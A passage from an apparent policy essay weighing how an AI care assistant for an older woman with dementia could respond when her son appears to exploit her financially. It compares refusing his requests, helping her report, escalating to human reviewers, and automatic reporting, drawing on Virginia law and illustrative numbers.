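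Daniel can print a deed or pay his loan with Ruth's bank card without the assistant, which lowers *B*. But he needs the assistant for the lie about Susan, which works because Ruth trusts the assistant and it keeps the log of her calls. The assistant also has a reason to refuse to tell that lie no matter how likely it is that Daniel is stealing, because it would be deceiving the person it serves.

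Resisting has limits too. Erickson writes that a fiduciary assistant should be an adviser, not a moral authority. It might refuse to take part in illegal or highly unethical acts, but still let people make risky choices. If Ruth understands that she is paying for Daniel's car and wants to continue, the assistant shouldn't resist Daniel on her behalf just because it thinks he should get a job.

### Four positions on reporting

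Daniel may go ahead with the house after the assistant refuses to help, so somebody has to decide whether to report him. An assistant could have a rule against reporting, help Ruth report him, pass the case to human reviewers who may report it, or contact the authorities directly.

One option is for the assistant never to report suspected exploitation. People tell an assistant more if they know it won't repeat what they say. Ruth may want to complain about Daniel without a caseworker coming to the door. Most flags may be false alarms, and even a correct report can leave her without the help that keeps her at home. Erickson's standard is similar. It would stop an assistant from disclosing information to third parties without the user's explicit permission, except in extraordinary circumstances. OpenAI and Anthropic already tell their models not to report people on their own initiative.

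But confidentiality is meant to protect Ruth, and in the worst cases it would mainly protect Daniel. He lives with her, and if he also keeps Susan away, perhaps nobody else knows about the deed. Lange argues that a company has a duty to look for harm that builds up gradually, and breaches that duty by staying ignorant of what it could find out. It would be strange to require a company to find out that Ruth is losing her house and then forbid it to do anything. Erickson also allows for extraordinary circumstances, but his example is a criminal investigation, in which the authorities would probably already be involved.

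**The assistant helps Ruth to report.** The decision remains hers, and nobody has to rely on an AI model's judgement of her son. The assistant could explain what a caseworker does, dial the hotline, and remind her what she wanted to say during the call. It could also ring Susan, who can make a report herself. Under the Code of Virginia's *§ 63.2-1610. Voluntary adult protective services*, the agency provides these services only if the adult asks for them or agrees, and stops if she changes her mind. Ruth is more likely to accept them if she has made the call herself. The same section forbids others to interfere with services she has agreed to, so Daniel couldn't lawfully send the caseworker away.

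The offer can help Ruth only if she knows that something is wrong, remembers it, and is willing to act. In the Virginia study of confirmed abuse, the victim didn't know what was happening in more than half of the cases that involved only money. The assistant can tell Ruth what it has seen, but by evening she may have forgotten, or Daniel may have changed her mind. The offer is still worth making, but it protects her least when her dementia is at its worst.

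**It passes the case to trained people who may report.** Reviewers can do things the assistant can't, such as phoning Ruth while Daniel is out, reading a power of attorney, or asking Susan what she knows. They can also take responsibility for the decision. Lange recommends something close to this for gradual harms, with written procedures, rules for escalating a case and named people who are accountable. The Code of Virginia's *§ 63.2-1606* already lets anyone who suspects exploitation report it, and gives people who report immunity from civil and criminal liability.

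Reviewing the flagged cases needn't cost much. In the earlier example, where exploitation occurred in 1% of 10,000 households, the assistants flagged 575 households. If each review took two hours at $50 an hour, the total would be $57,500, or less than $6 for each of the 10,000 households.

The harder problem is privacy, because strangers at a company would read what a confused woman says in her own kitchen, mostly in families where nothing is wrong. Lange concedes that a duty to detect harm gives the company more power over the user, because it has to observe her more closely. Reviewers may also report doubtful cases to protect themselves, as bank staff might. The company could reduce these risks by showing reviewers only the relevant passages and letting outsiders check a sample of decisions. Ruth should also be told about the reviews at set-up, in words she can follow.

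The assistant could report directly, under a law like the one that protects bank staff. Direct reporting would be fast, and no employee would have to read Ruth's conversations. It would work at small companies that can't afford reviewers, and a manager who feared losing Daniel's subscription couldn't quietly drop the case. Congress could set the standard of evidence, require testing, and give immunity to companies that met the standard.

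The comparison with banks fails because the Senior Safe Act protects a trained person who has taken reasonable care, and an automatic report involves no such person. At the error rates in the same example, assistants in a million homes would send 57,500 reports, of which 49,500 would be about honest families. Agencies that already receive about 1.5 million reports a year would have to sort through them. Automatic reports would also be easy to abuse. If Susan wanted to take over her mother's affairs, she could coach Ruth to say that Daniel steals, and the assistant's report would trigger an investigation.

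For now, the assistant should help Ruth report if she can, and pass the case to reviewers if she can't and the loss would be large and hard to reverse. The house would meet that test, unlike the car loan. A reviewer should phone Ruth alone before she signs anything. If she says Daniel has threatened to put her in a home unless she gives him the house, the reviewer should report it. If she says she has always wanted him to have it, and her own lawyer confirms this, the reviewer should close the case. Assistants shouldn't report relatives directly until somebody has measured how often they make wrongful accusations in real homes.

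### Whether families would avoid an assistant that may report them

Relatives often choose these assistants, and few people want to buy something that might report them. Honest relatives have reason to worry, because a parent with dementia may accuse them falsely. They may choose a rival product, or buy none and leave their parents without the reminders and company. Dishonest relatives have even more reason to avoid the assistants, which would then end up mainly in homes that don't need the protection.

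Suppose 10,000 families are considering an assistant and relatives are exploiting the older person in 100 of them. The possibility of a report puts off 60 of those 100 families and 10% of the honest ones, which leaves 40 exploited people with the assistant. If it notices the exploitation in 32 of those cases and reviewers manage to help in a quarter of the 32, eight people are better off, while 990 older people in honest families go without an assistant. On these invented numbers, a policy of reporting looks like a mistake. If the policy put off only 1% of honest families, 99 older people in those families would go without, and the choice would be much closer.

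A well-designed reporting policy would put off few honest families. The company can tell them at set-up that the assistant will never contact the authorities by itself, that a trained person will speak to their parent before making any report, and that ordinary disagreements about money won't lead to one. Many relatives might welcome the policy, since the same reviewers could catch theft by a paid carer or fraud by a telephone scammer. Hiding the policy would be worse, because families would eventually hear about a report and stop trusting the product.

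People keep their money in banks whose staff must report suspected exploitation, but this is weak evidence that families would accept an assistant that does the same, because they can do without an AI companion much more easily than without a bank. Some banks that used hold laws, which let them delay suspicious transactions, also saw customers close their accounts. A law covering every assistant would stop families from switching to one with no reviewers, but they could still decide not to buy one.

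The 60 exploited people whose relatives avoid the assistant may not lose much. A mother may be better off without an assistant that obeys her dishonest son, since it would have told her that her daughter never calls and reported her suspicions to him every evening.

The company should worry about the honest families, and it can also make it harder for one angry relative to end the service. If Daniel cancels after the assistant refuses to help with the house, the company could keep Ruth's reminders running for a month and ask whether she wants to continue in her own name.
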